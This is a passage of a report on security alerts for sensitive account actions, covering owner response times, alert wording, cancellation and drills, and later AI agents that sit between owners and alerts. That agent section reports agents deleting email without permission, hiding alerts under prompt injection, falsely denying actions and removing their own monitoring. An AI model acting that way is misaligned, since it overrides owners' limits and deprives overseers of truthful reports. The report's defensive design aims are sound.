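People may overestimate how quickly they respond to security alerts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trying to Access My Account?*, surveyed 258 Americans about security emails they hadn't triggered, and 76% said they check them immediately. The researchers also sent imitation Google alerts to 15 students who thought they had signed up for an interview about web design. Nine looked at the alerts only after a long time, and six glanced at them and took them for spam. Those six had reason to be suspicious, since the researchers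 had used a website for sending fake emails.

In the survey by Wei and colleagues, 46% suspected that such alerts were phishing, compared with 1% in the experiment by Markert and colleagues. Much of the gap may come from the questions, because Wei and colleagues gave people a list of possible senders, while Markert and colleagues asked an open question about why the email had arrived. About 12% of the group (14 people) gave suspicion as their reason for not acting, and that figure may be a better guide.

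About 65% of those surveyed said they would sign in to look for suspicious activity and do nothing if they found none. During a security delay, an account can look normal until the deadline, which is another reason to show the pending action on the first screen after sign-in.

None of these studies measured how many owners cancel a pending action. Deciding whether to cancel may be easier than judging a login, because people usually know whether they asked to change their bank account. To judge a login alert, they have to compare places and devices. Markert and colleagues chose "California" and "Chrome on Windows" because those details would match as many Americans as possible.

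### What the alert should contain

An owner alert needs to give the action, the time it takes effect, a way to stop it and a way to check that the message is real. A broker could send this:

> **Subject:** New bank account for your withdrawals starts Friday at 3 pm
>
> On Tuesday at 2:10 pm, someone signed in to your account and asked to send your withdrawals to a new bank account ending in 4471. The change takes effect on Friday 15 January at 3:00 pm, London time.
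>
> If this was you, you don't need to do anything.
>
> If it wasn't, stop the change now. Open our app or type our usual web address, then choose "Stop a change" and enter the code 582 931. You don't need to sign in, and we will not ask for your password. You can also call the number on your last statement.

The subject line includes the action and the deadline because some people read nothing else. Only 15% of the 72 real login alerts that Markert and colleagues collected had details such as the browser in the subject line. Giving the deadline as a date and time works better than "in 72 hours" because the owner may open the email a day late.

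Almost all of the 72 alerts explained what to do about an unfamiliar login, and the usual advice was to change the password. Only 9% had a button for reporting the login. Changing the password may keep the attacker out without cancelling a pending request, so the alert should tell the owner to cancel the request first.

Owners also need to know why they should act. In an experiment with Americans affected by data breaches, *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) compared messages about the threat, messages about how to deal with it, and messages that combined the two. Only people who received the combined message were significantly more likely than the control group to report changing their password. The effect was small, and the three kinds of message did not differ significantly.

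In *Was This You?*, Sahin, Sahin and Li (2025) asked 20 people to design their own login alert from parts of real ones. Fifteen wanted an alarming subject line, but participants generally distrusted words such as "Urgent". A plain statement of what will happen when the delay ends, and on what day, is alarming enough without them. Nineteen participants also wanted the alert to explain what to do if the login was their own.

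The alert also has to be easy to see. Most people in the survey by Wei and colleagues read security emails on a phone. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one man couldn't find an on-screen notification even after leaning in, and agreed it was "very small". Another participant quickly spotted a fake sign-in email because it named the wrong city, so a familiar detail such as a city can help more than a browser version or an IP address.

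### Showing that the alert is real

Scammers copy security alerts, and in April 2026 some got Apple to send their message in a real one. TechRepublic's *New Apple Phishing Scam Uses Fake $899 iPhone Purchase Alert* describes how an attacker created an Apple account and typed the scam message, including a number to call, into the first-name and last-name fields. The attacker then changed the account's shipping information, which made Apple automatically send a security email containing the message.

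Apple addressed the email to the attacker, who could pass it on to victims through a mailing list, according to Malwarebytes' *Real Apple notifications are being used to drive tech support scams* (2026). The victims saw a genuine Apple sender, and the attacker's address in the email could make them think a stranger had got into their account.

Some companies recommend checking the sender's address, but a victim of this attack who did so would have found nothing wrong. A service can prevent the attack by leaving out of its alerts any text that users can write freely. But people like personal details in alerts, and 11 of the 20 participants in the study by Sahin and colleagues wanted their name or username in the subject line. The service could instead include the last digits of an account number, which are also personal but which a scammer can't turn into a message.

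Some owners may ignore a real warning because they think it is a scam. For *I'm 73, you can't expect me to have multiple passwords* (2025), researchers showed older adults in Ireland a notification that their password had been compromised, and three said they would ignore it for this reason. The researchers told them that such notifications can be real, and that the safe response is to go to the website without clicking on the notification.

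In the study by Sahin and colleagues, 10 of the 12 participants who had received an alert about a malicious login avoided the link in the email and went to the website themselves. If the only way to cancel is a link, cautious owners may not use it. The typed code in the example lets them cancel from a page they found on their own.

### Cancelling without the password

An owner who can no longer sign in can cancel with the code in the alert or with a link that contains a longer code. Some mail systems automatically open links to scan them, so the link should lead to a page with a "Stop" button instead of cancelling immediately.

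The service may send the cancellation code to two email addresses, a phone and a letterbox, and anyone who finds one copy can use it. As with a cancelled change of address, the code should therefore only stop the request and lock the account down, so that someone who steals it can't log in or take any money.

Some Bitcoin wallet designs build in this separation. In a vault, a withdrawal has to wait, and a separate recovery key can cancel it in the meantime. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) describes a version in which the recovery key can only lock the money up again. A thief who steals both the spending and recovery keys still can't take the money, because the owner can keep cancelling. But the thief can also cancel the owner's withdrawals, so the two may end up in a stalemate.

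NIST's guidelines apply a similar principle to lost or stolen login devices. Signing in may require two factors, but the owner needs only one, such as a password, to report a device as compromised. NIST reasons that failing to disable a compromised device usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake.

A service can also let the owner cancel requests with a second factor that an attacker has replaced. The owner's old phone could no longer approve logins, but it could still cancel requests for as long as the service keeps sending alerts to the old contact details. If the service accepted only the current second factor, only the attacker could cancel.

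### When attackers abuse the cancel button

An attacker can use the cancel button to keep a stolen account. When the owner asks to recover it, the service alerts every address on file, and the attacker may be reading one of them. If recovery takes three days and the service lets the attacker cancel every request on the second day, the owner never gets back in.

A minimum age for addresses, devices and sessions doesn't stop an attacker who controls one of the old addresses, so the service also needs to limit cancellations. After the second cancellation, it could freeze the account and have staff check the identity of both sides. The attacker could then delay the owner for four days plus the time the check takes.

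Attackers can also wear the owner down with repeated requests. An owner with a 90% chance of stopping each request has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of stopping ten in a row. *Phoenix* (2021) describes a cryptocurrency vault designed to handle a thief who keeps making withdrawals with a stolen everyday key. The owner can use a higher-level key to cancel all pending withdrawals at once and lock the vault until a chosen date. The lock can be extended but never shortened, even by someone who steals the higher-level key.

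An attacker can use a false alarm to steal the owner's money. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes an attacker who secretly steals the keys to the owner's emergency wallet and then sets off an alert. The owner moves everything to the emergency wallet, and the attacker takes it from there. Phone scammers do much the same when they pose as a bank's fraud department and tell customers to move their savings to a "safe account". Cancelling should leave the money where it is, and the alert should never ask the owner to move it.

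### How long owners take

A cancel button improves security only if the delay is long enough for the alert to arrive and the owner to respond. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies systems that exchange messages with the owner, such as a bank that emails a customer about a payment. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) proves that these exchanges add no security if messages can take any length of time to arrive. For every such system, there is one at least as secure that only checks which passwords, devices or other credentials each person can present. Without a time limit on delivery, the service can't distinguish an owner who has no objection from one whose objection is still on its way.

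Of the 2012 recovery times from Bursztein and colleagues, 22% were within an hour and 50% were within 13 hours. These times run from when Google's systems flagged the account as hijacked to when the owner began the recovery process, so they give a rough idea of how long owners need to notice and react.

The published chart ends at about 35 hours and gives no figure for 72. A Weibull curve, often used for waiting times, can be fitted to the two known points, with *t* in hours:

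F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.248 × t^0.4)

It gives about 75% at 72 hours. This is only a guess, and the true figure could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

| Delay | Owners in the sample who had reacted | Share of all owners, if 30% never recovered their account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22% | 15% |
| 13 hours | 50% | 35% |
| 72 hours | About 75% (extrapolated) | About 52% |

The middle column makes every delay look more effective than it is because the sample leaves out owners who never recovered their accounts. The 30% in the last column is only an example, since the study doesn't give the real share.

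The sample is also too optimistic because some hijackings had been going on for a while before Google flagged them. Some owners also noticed because their password had stopped working or Google had disabled the account, neither of which happens when a change of bank details is pending. On the other hand, Google was already sending alerts, which the researchers credit for the fastest recoveries, and more people now carry a phone that shows their email.

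Newer figures suggest that many people take longer. In a survey reported in *Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity* (2024), 35% of identity theft victims thought the misuse had lasted a day or less before they discovered it, another 23% said up to a week, and 15% said up to a month. By this measure, a 72-hour delay would be long enough for between 35% and 58% of victims to notice. The survey relies on memory and covers more than account takeover. About half of the victims discovered the misuse themselves, and service providers told the rest.

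People can be even slower when nothing seems to be at stake. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 study of LinkedIn users who were told to reset their passwords. Only about 46% did, after an average of 26 days. Those emails had no deadline, and an alert with one should get more people to act, and sooner.

A one-hour delay is too short for most owners. Half a day is better, but the owner may be asleep for much of it. For actions that could cost someone their savings, three days with a new alert each day is a more sensible minimum.

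### Which events deserve an alert

People stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless. Suppose a customer signs in 200 times a year and changes their contact details once every two years. Google's hijacking rate of nine a day per million active users is about 0.0033 per user per year. If the service sends an alert for every login, hijackers would cause about one in 61,000 of them. Hijackers changed the recovery options in 21% of the 2012 cases, so they would cause about one in 700 alerts about changed contact details. That share is still small, but it is more than 80 times higher, and customers who have just changed their own details will be expecting the alert.

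Markert and colleagues found that several services, including Etsy and Tumblr, sent an alert for every login. Only 9% of their participants wanted that, while 66% wanted to hear about suspicious activity. Google alerts users to changed settings, blocked suspicious logins and activity it is confident is unusual. Bursztein and colleagues stress sending few alerts so that users know each one matters.

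An event is generally worth an alert if it would help an attacker take money, lock out the owner or hide later alerts, and the owner can still do something about it. New contact details, new login factors, recovery requests, new payees and switched-off alerts all qualify, but a routine login from the owner's usual laptop doesn't. Logins from new devices are worth an alert too, but it should look different from alerts about pending actions, so that owners who have learned to ignore login alerts still open the ones about pending actions.

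Owners who are tired of alerts may also turn them off. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, 8% of respondents said they would respond to a security alert by unsubscribing. About 8% of the real alerts that Markert and colleagues collected had an unsubscribe link. Alerts about sensitive actions shouldn't have one, especially since an attacker with access to the mailbox could click it.

### Running live drills

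A service can test the whole process, from alert to cancellation, by staging attacks on the accounts of people who have agreed to take part. Participants should know that a drill will happen in the next three months, but not when or how. The money should be fake, and the service should tell them afterwards what happened.

| Drill | What the tester does | When the drill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change a contact | Replaces the owner's email address, waits for the hold to end and requests a withdrawal | The withdrawal goes through |
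| Add a filter | Creates a mailbox rule that deletes the service's emails, then requests a new payee | The payee becomes active |
| Silence one channel | Turns off app notifications or blocks texts, then requests a new payee | The payee becomes active |

The tester should record when each alert was sent, when it arrived, when the owner opened it and when they cancelled, to show which step failed. The service should add another channel if the alert never arrived, and make the wording clearer if the owner read it but did nothing. Some drills should start on a Friday evening or during a holiday, because attackers can choose times when owners are less likely to see an alert. The service should also check how often people cancel changes they made themselves, since an alarming alert may lead many of them to do so.

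Suppose that 30 owners take part and all 30 cancel in time. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If *n* drills produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 drills without a failure, the limit is about 10% (9.5% exactly), so the system could still fail one owner in ten. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 drills without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%.

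The calculation applies only to the kind of attack tested. If the 30 drills include 10 of each kind in the table, the limit for each kind is about 26%. Thirty drills on the same three people also aren't 30 independent tests, because someone who has just been through one will be looking out for the next. Even first-time participants know a drill is coming, so real owners will probably miss more alerts than they do.

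## How an AI agent can come between the owner and an alert

Some owners no longer open their own email, so they may miss even a clear alert. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting AI agents sort his inbox. At first he kept checking it himself as well. A few months later he was comfortable relying on the agents' morning summaries and a checklist of emails that needed a reply, because the agents were very good at cutting out noise and spam. He is a technology writer who tests several agents at once, so he is hardly typical, but an alert emailed to him has to get through an agent's sorting before he sees it.

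### How an agent differs from an intruder

Many defences against account takeover are designed to detect a stranger, including login alerts, Gmail's checks on new filters and Defender's search for suspicious inbox rules. An agent is unlikely to trigger them because it works inside a legitimate session with permissions the owner granted.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a company that gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems and email. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job. The agent is a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The guidance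 recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out managing a mailbox that receives security alerts and password-reset links.

An agent may also read the mail before the owner does. An owner who checks the inbox may see an alert before an intruder deletes it by hand, but one who reads only the agent's summary won't see an alert the summary omits, even if it is still in the inbox. Read-only access therefore stops an agent from deleting alerts but not from leaving them out of its summary.

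### Where an agent can sit in the alert chain

The link of the chain that an agent controls depends on its job.

| What the agent does | Link it controls | How the alert can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts or deletes the mail | Delivery | The agent archives the alert or marks it as read |
| Summarises notifications | Noticing and understanding | The summary omits the deadline or changes the meaning |
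| Answers the owner's questions in a chat | Understanding and deciding to act | The agent tells the owner that nothing is wrong |
| Holds the login of the tool that sends alerts | Sending | The alert never goes out |
| Runs on the device that displays alerts | Noticing and cancelling | The agent closes the alert or presses the wrong button |

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition to attack AI agents, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one email contains planted instructions. If the attack works, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user an ordinary-looking reply. An agent could hide an owner alert in the same way, without creating an inbox rule that Defender could detect.

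A notification summariser is much simpler than an agent, but it can still change what the owner reads. Apple's software automatically summarises notifications, texts and emails on hundreds of millions of devices, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. In December 2024 the BBC complained that the feature had shown false headlines next to its logo, including one about a murder suspect. Apple then suspended the summaries for news apps (Silicon UK, *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*). They later returned with a warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines" (Pixel Envy, *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*).

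Those errors reached real users. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that Apple's summariser invented a connection in 15% of 900 ambiguous social scenarios. A good owner alert isn't ambiguous, so the rate for alerts is probably much lower. A vague summary seems a more likely problem than a false one. "New bank account for your withdrawals starts Friday at 3 pm" could become "Update about your withdrawals", which is accurate but gives the owner no reason to hurry.

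An owner who sees a puzzling alert, such as one about changed bank details, may ask the agent whether it made the change. The answer then comes from the system that may have made it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes a consultant who learned from his agent that a job was done. The agent had successfully arranged for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes and had checked the pickup on a doorbell camera.

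Agents' reports can leave out important facts. In the experiments for *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran planted code disguised as an ordinary software module. Their final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of 62 trials. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week laboratory study of agents with email and chat accounts, also found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task but the state of the system contradicted their reports.

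Both of these are demonstrations, but OpenAI found a real case in October 2026. An agent removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An agent can control alerts if it holds the login of the tool that sends them. A bank customer's agent wouldn't normally have this control, because the bank sends its own alerts. But a small company might have a script that posts in a chat channel whenever someone changes a supplier's bank details. An agent that maintains the script could stop the posts, reword them or add false ones. In a separate real incident in October 2026, an OpenAI agent suppressed automatic alerts to the company's security team, ABC News reports.

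An agent that runs on the owner's device and controls the screen and mouse can close a notification or press "This was me" before the owner looks, much as phone malware with the accessibility permission can. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on agents that used a computer this way succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email directly.

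One agent often does several of these jobs. If it sorts the mail, writes the morning summary and answers questions, an owner who reads the summary and then asks about it may feel that they have checked twice, even though both checks depend on the same agent.

### Why an agent might lose an alert

An alert can disappear because an attacker has hijacked the agent by prompt injection, the agent has made an honest mistake, or the model behind it has misbehaved on its own.

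The prompt injection figures come from demonstrations. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these as upper bounds for a single attempt, since the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked for extra safety filters to be turned off. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

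Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each email had a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent and the attempts were independent, 139 emails would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An owner who read only summaries might not notice so many strange emails, though they would if they still read their inbox.

Hijacked agents don't always hide what they have done. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply passed the judges about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. In some of the other cases, a careful owner might have spotted a clue in the reply.

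The clearest example of an honest mistake happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried an agent built with OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to ask before acting, but it started deleting her emails without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of a long conversation to make room for more.

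Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue noticed while it was happening, but an owner who was asleep could have lost any alert in that inbox.

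Agents may overstep by mistake at least as often as under attack. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined agent that archives and deletes some emails after its owner asked it only to suggest which ones to archive or delete. The paper's 286 test tasks are built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

The agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 test runs. In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into overstepping, so the rates in everyday use could be much lower. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% compared with 21.6%), but consulting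 may not have been the reason.

Misbehaviour by the model itself is harder to identify. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. An agent might remove a monitoring tool by mistake because it misread an instruction, but a misreading is a less plausible explanation if the agent then falsely denies removing it. OpenAI suggested that its agents' behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

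These causes affect the chance of stopping an attack differently. Honest mistakes happen whether or not anyone is attacking. If an agent loses 2% of alerts by mistake, a first factor of 0.9 in the earlier formula falls only to 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88. A hijacked agent loses alerts when the owner needs them. If 30% of attacks also hijack the agent and make it hide every alert about them, the first factor falls to 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.62. Even without an attacker, an agent that hides alerts about its own unauthorised actions also keeps them from the owner when they are needed.

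An agent may also repeat its mistakes. If it filed a bank's first alert under promotions, it will probably file the second one there too. Sending a new alert every morning therefore helps less when an agent misfiled the first one than when the owner missed it.

### The case for letting agents read alerts

The experiment by Markert and colleagues showed that people aren't very good at handling alerts either. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can read an alert at 3 am and compare it with what the owner did that day. If an attacker floods the inbox with junk mail, an agent could find the bank's alert far sooner than the owner.

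Some companies already use agents in this way. A data scientist at a large retailer told Goldman about a system in which agents investigate security warnings, filter out false alarms and decide which warnings need further attention. He said the agents work within tight limits because a wrong decision either blocks real customers or lets an attacker in. Adding a person doesn't always help. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, warns in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that users may ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates only an illusion of oversight.

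These are good reasons to send the agent a copy of each alert, but not to send alerts only through the agent. Suppose an owner who gets the alert directly notices it in time in 60% of attacks. Suppose also that a working agent flags 95% of alerts and the owner always reads what it flags, but that in 30% of attacks the attacker has hijacked the agent, which then hides the alert.

| Who receives the alert | Agent works properly | Agent is hijacked | Overall |
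|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent only | 95% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Both, independently | 98% | 60% | 86.6% |

With these numbers, alerting only the agent works slightly better than alerting only the owner, and this would hold until attackers hijacked the agent in about 37% of attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how often they actually hijack it. Alerting both works much better than alerting either alone, because the owner can still notice the alert if the agent is hijacked.

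The direct copy has to go to a place that the agent can't access and the owner still checks. A second email to the same inbox meets neither condition. If the owner has come to rely on the agent and notices only 20% of direct alerts, the overall figure for sending to both falls from 86.6% to 73.2%.

Sending the owner a direct copy of an alert takes little of their attention if the service does so only for pending sensitive actions and leaves the much more frequent login alerts to the agent.

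As with a trusted contact, the service could let the agent pause a suspicious request but not approve one. A hijacked agent could still keep blocking the owner's requests, so the limits on repeated cancellations should apply to agents too.

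## Sending alerts about an agent by a route the agent cannot touch

An owner can let an agent handle their email and payments and still find out about a pending action, as long as the alert doesn't pass through the agent at any point. This takes five rules:

1. The service that receives the action sends the alert. For a payment that is the bank, for a software release the registry, and for a new mail filter the mail provider. If the action takes place on the owner's own computer, a separate program that sees the real action sends the alert. The agent never sends it.
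2. The sender works out the wording from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
3. The alert goes to a device or account for which the agent has no password, open session or other credentials.
4. The agent can't change the contact details, notification settings or mail filters that the alert depends on.
5. The owner can cancel the action and revoke the agent's access without going through the agent.

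A bank can easily break the second rule by accident if it copies "New payee: City Water" from the request, because the agent supplied that name. The account number is safer to show because it determines where the money will go. The name is reliable only if the bank has checked it with the bank that holds the account.

The service has to enforce the fourth rule. The Frontier Model Forum sees value in limiting an agent's tools and actions from outside its reasoning, where planted text can't override the limits. Telling the agent never to touch the filters isn't such a limit, because an agent can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did.

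An agent that works in a browser signed in as the owner has all the owner's permissions. The service can give the agent its own login with fewer permissions, or ask for confirmation on the owner's phone before changing any of these settings.

Yue also could not use her phone to stop her agent, which is the reason for the fifth rule. Cancelling should also revoke the agent's access, just as it should sign out an intruder.

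### Trusted path and "what you see is what you sign"

These rules draw on two older ideas from computer security. One is the trusted path, which has to work in both directions, so that the owner sees the true details and only the owner's answer reaches the system.

The other idea, "what you see is what you sign", comes from digital signatures. A signature covers the exact contents of a file, but the signer sees only what a program displays. If the two differ, someone can sign a contract they have never read. The principle requires the display to match what the person signs.

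Some banks apply both ideas by giving customers a small device with its own screen. If a customer enters a payment of £200 to an electrician and malware on the computer changes it to £2,000 for someone else, the web page still shows £200, but the device shows the payment the bank received, so the customer can refuse it. A hardware wallet, which stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, works similarly. The computer can send the wallet a transfer to sign, but it can't change what the wallet's screen shows.

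These displays are better for approvals than for alerts. A card reader in a drawer shows nothing until someone starts an approval on it. That works for an approval hold, but during a self-expiring delay the owner needs something that gets their attention, such as a phone. The display also can't help an owner who starts with the wrong details. If the account number came from a fake invoice, the screen will correctly show the fraudster's account.

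### Weng's four conditions

Many coding agents ask their owner before running a risky command, but the agent itself writes the summary that the owner approves. Researchers have shown that a compromised agent can forge these messages. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering:** A trusted program outside the agent describes the action, using the action itself.
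2. **Faithfulness:** The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as reading passwords, sending data over the network or deleting something for good.
3. **Trusted path:** The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
4. **Binding to execution:** Approval of one action can't authorise a different one.

The fourth condition implies that any edit during a security delay should restart the delay and trigger a new alert. Otherwise, an agent could change a payee's account number after the alert has gone out, and the owner would have read about a different action from the one that takes place.

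Watching an agent is harder than displaying a transfer on a hardware wallet, which can simply show an amount and a recipient. An agent's commands can be long and obscure, and no program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version of the second condition, in which the program marks as "uninspectable" any action it can't classify and asks the owner about it.

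Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that analyses commands, describes them and ties each approval to one exact command. Weng assumed a trusted path and a way to force the agent's actions through it, but the prototype includes neither. The tests used a simple stand-in for a hijacked agent, so they show how well the prototype recognises risky commands but not whether a real agent could get around it.

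The main tests used two public collections of commands that Weng had no part in writing:

| Collection | Commands | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to abuse ordinary system tools | 1,330 | 10.0% passed silently |
| Everyday uses of such tools | 28,798 | 87.0% marked uninspectable |

Of the 1,330 abusive commands, the prototype identified a specific danger in 405 and marked 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133 passed without a prompt, and all of them used tools on the prototype's trusted list. Most of the everyday commands marked uninspectable used a tool that wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce needless prompts but let more abuse through.

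Weng assumes that attackers know the whole design, and such an attacker would choose a command that passes, so the 10.0% is not an attacker's chance of success. However, a few of the 133, such as creating an empty folder, do little harm by themselves.

The prototype also caught all 22 attacks in a smaller test that Weng designed. Weng gives this result less weight because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own tests but missed common kinds of abuse.

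### What this means for alert volume

The prototype would ask the owner about 95.9% of the everyday commands. An agent that runs 200 commands a day would trigger about 192 prompts. The real number would probably be lower, because the collection covers thousands of rarely used tools, while most agents use a few common ones repeatedly. But with even 20 prompts a day, an owner would soon start approving without reading, and might then treat an alert from their bank the same way.

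A bank receives a request to add a payee as a form with an account number in it, so it knows what the request will do without decoding anything and can send alerts only for the few kinds of action that matter. If the same agent added six payees a year, the bank would send six alerts about them, whereas the prototype would produce about 70,000 prompts a year at its measured rate.

The alert should therefore come from the service wherever there is one. A program on the owner's computer is still useful for actions that don't go through an outside service, such as deleting local backups. For most other commands, restricting which files and accounts the agent can reach is better than asking the owner each time. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the owner's credentials and has no access to the alerts. This mode is enough for tasks such as comparing prices.

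### Approval on a separate device

A login standard from 2021 already separates the device that makes a request from the device that approves it. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, had bank tellers, call centres and shop payment terminals in mind. The standard, usually called CIBA, works as follows:

1. An application asks the user's login provider for approval and identifies the user, for example by account number.
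2. The provider chooses how to contact the user, typically on their phone.
3. The user proves their identity there and approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, the application receives an access token, which lets it carry out the action. If time runs out first, it has to make a new request.

CIBA also suits AI agents. Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* offers it for cases such as an agent that has found a flight and needs the owner's permission to buy it. The agent takes the application's place. The provider contacts the owner, as the first rule requires, and the owner answers on a separate device. The agent does not get permission if the owner doesn't answer.

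CIBA doesn't fully meet the second rule, because the requester writes the message the user sees, and a hijacked agent could write a misleading one. Fernandez and colleagues intended the message to help the user match the request on one device with the approval on the other, for example by showing the same short code on both.

Auth0, which sells login software, can also show the owner structured details such as the amount, the recipient and both account numbers. According to Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, the requester supplies these too, but Auth0 copies the approved details into the access token. If the agent shows the owner a payment of $25 and the owner approves it, the agent gets a token for $25. The bank can then refuse any payment that doesn't match the token, but it has to make this comparison itself, and it can't check a field such as the reason for the payment.

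The time limit also affects where the request goes. If the company has enabled both channels, Auth0 sends requests that last up to five minutes to the owner's phone as app notifications, and longer ones, up to 72 hours, by email. The requester chooses the time limit, so a request that gives the owner a day to answer would go to a mailbox the agent may be reading. The owner has to log in after following the link in the email, so access to the mailbox may not be enough to approve the request, but it would be enough if the agent could reset the owner's password by email.

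A five-minute delay is too short for an owner who is asleep, and a one-day delay means using email. For delays of a day or more, a bank should send the alert through its own app and keep it there until the delay ends.

CIBA has an optional safeguard against unwanted requests. The user chooses a secret code, and the provider contacts them only if the requester supplies it. The requester must ask for the code each time and must not store it. The safeguard works less well with an agent, because an owner who types the code into a chat gives it to the agent, which may keep a record of the conversation.

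In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft standard for actions that need approval before a company's rules allow them. In its example, an agent tries to make a supplier payment above a set limit. The system tells the agent that the payment needs approval, a manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the system checks the rules again before the payment goes through.

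### Agent wallets and payment protocols

The payments company Stripe lets agents buy things through Link, its consumer wallet. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains that the agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller. If the customer approves on the Link website or in the app within 30 minutes, the agent receives a single-use payment credential. The agent never sees the customer's real card number.

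Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that Link itself notifies customers and lets them manage their connected agents. This follows the first rule and much of the fifth. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* also describes how a developer can end the agent's access, but an owner shouldn't have to depend on the developer in an emergency.

Link is weaker on the second rule. The agent writes the explanation the customer reads, which must be at least 100 characters long. If the agent pays through an ordinary card form, it also supplies the seller's name and web address. For the other two types of payment, Link itself identifies the seller.

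Whether Link meets the third rule depends on the owner's setup. An agent that controls a browser signed in to Link could presumably approve its own request, so it is safer to approve requests on a phone the agent can't use. The wallet also covers only purchases made through it, so an agent may be able to bypass it by paying with a card saved in the owner's browser.

AP2, a payment protocol from Google, treats the agent as a potential attacker and applies Weng's fourth condition to shopping. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the owner to approve purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software doesn't use a language model. The shop signs the contents of the basket, and the owner's approval includes a fingerprint calculated from those contents. If anything in the basket changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the shop must reject the purchase.

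An agent can still operate some screens that don't use a language model. An ordinary web page could qualify as a trusted surface, but an agent that controls the browser might be able to press its buttons. Approval should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a key on the owner's phone.

AP2 also lets an owner approve limits in advance, such as running shoes for under $150, and leave the agent to complete the purchase alone. Afterwards, the receipts go to the agent, the company that supplied the payment credential and sometimes the card network. The protocol doesn't send one to the owner, so the bank or wallet should send its own alert. These alerts will matter more as owners approve fewer purchases individually. Hill writes that Link plans to let people choose when agents can act without further approval.

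Companies may eventually settle on a shared approach. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops login standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, reports that Google has contributed AP2 for the alliance to standardise. Mastercard has contributed a related system for proving what an owner authorised. A bank could use a record of that authorisation to tell the owner which of their instructions the agent claimed to be following.

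### A new payee under a 24-hour delay

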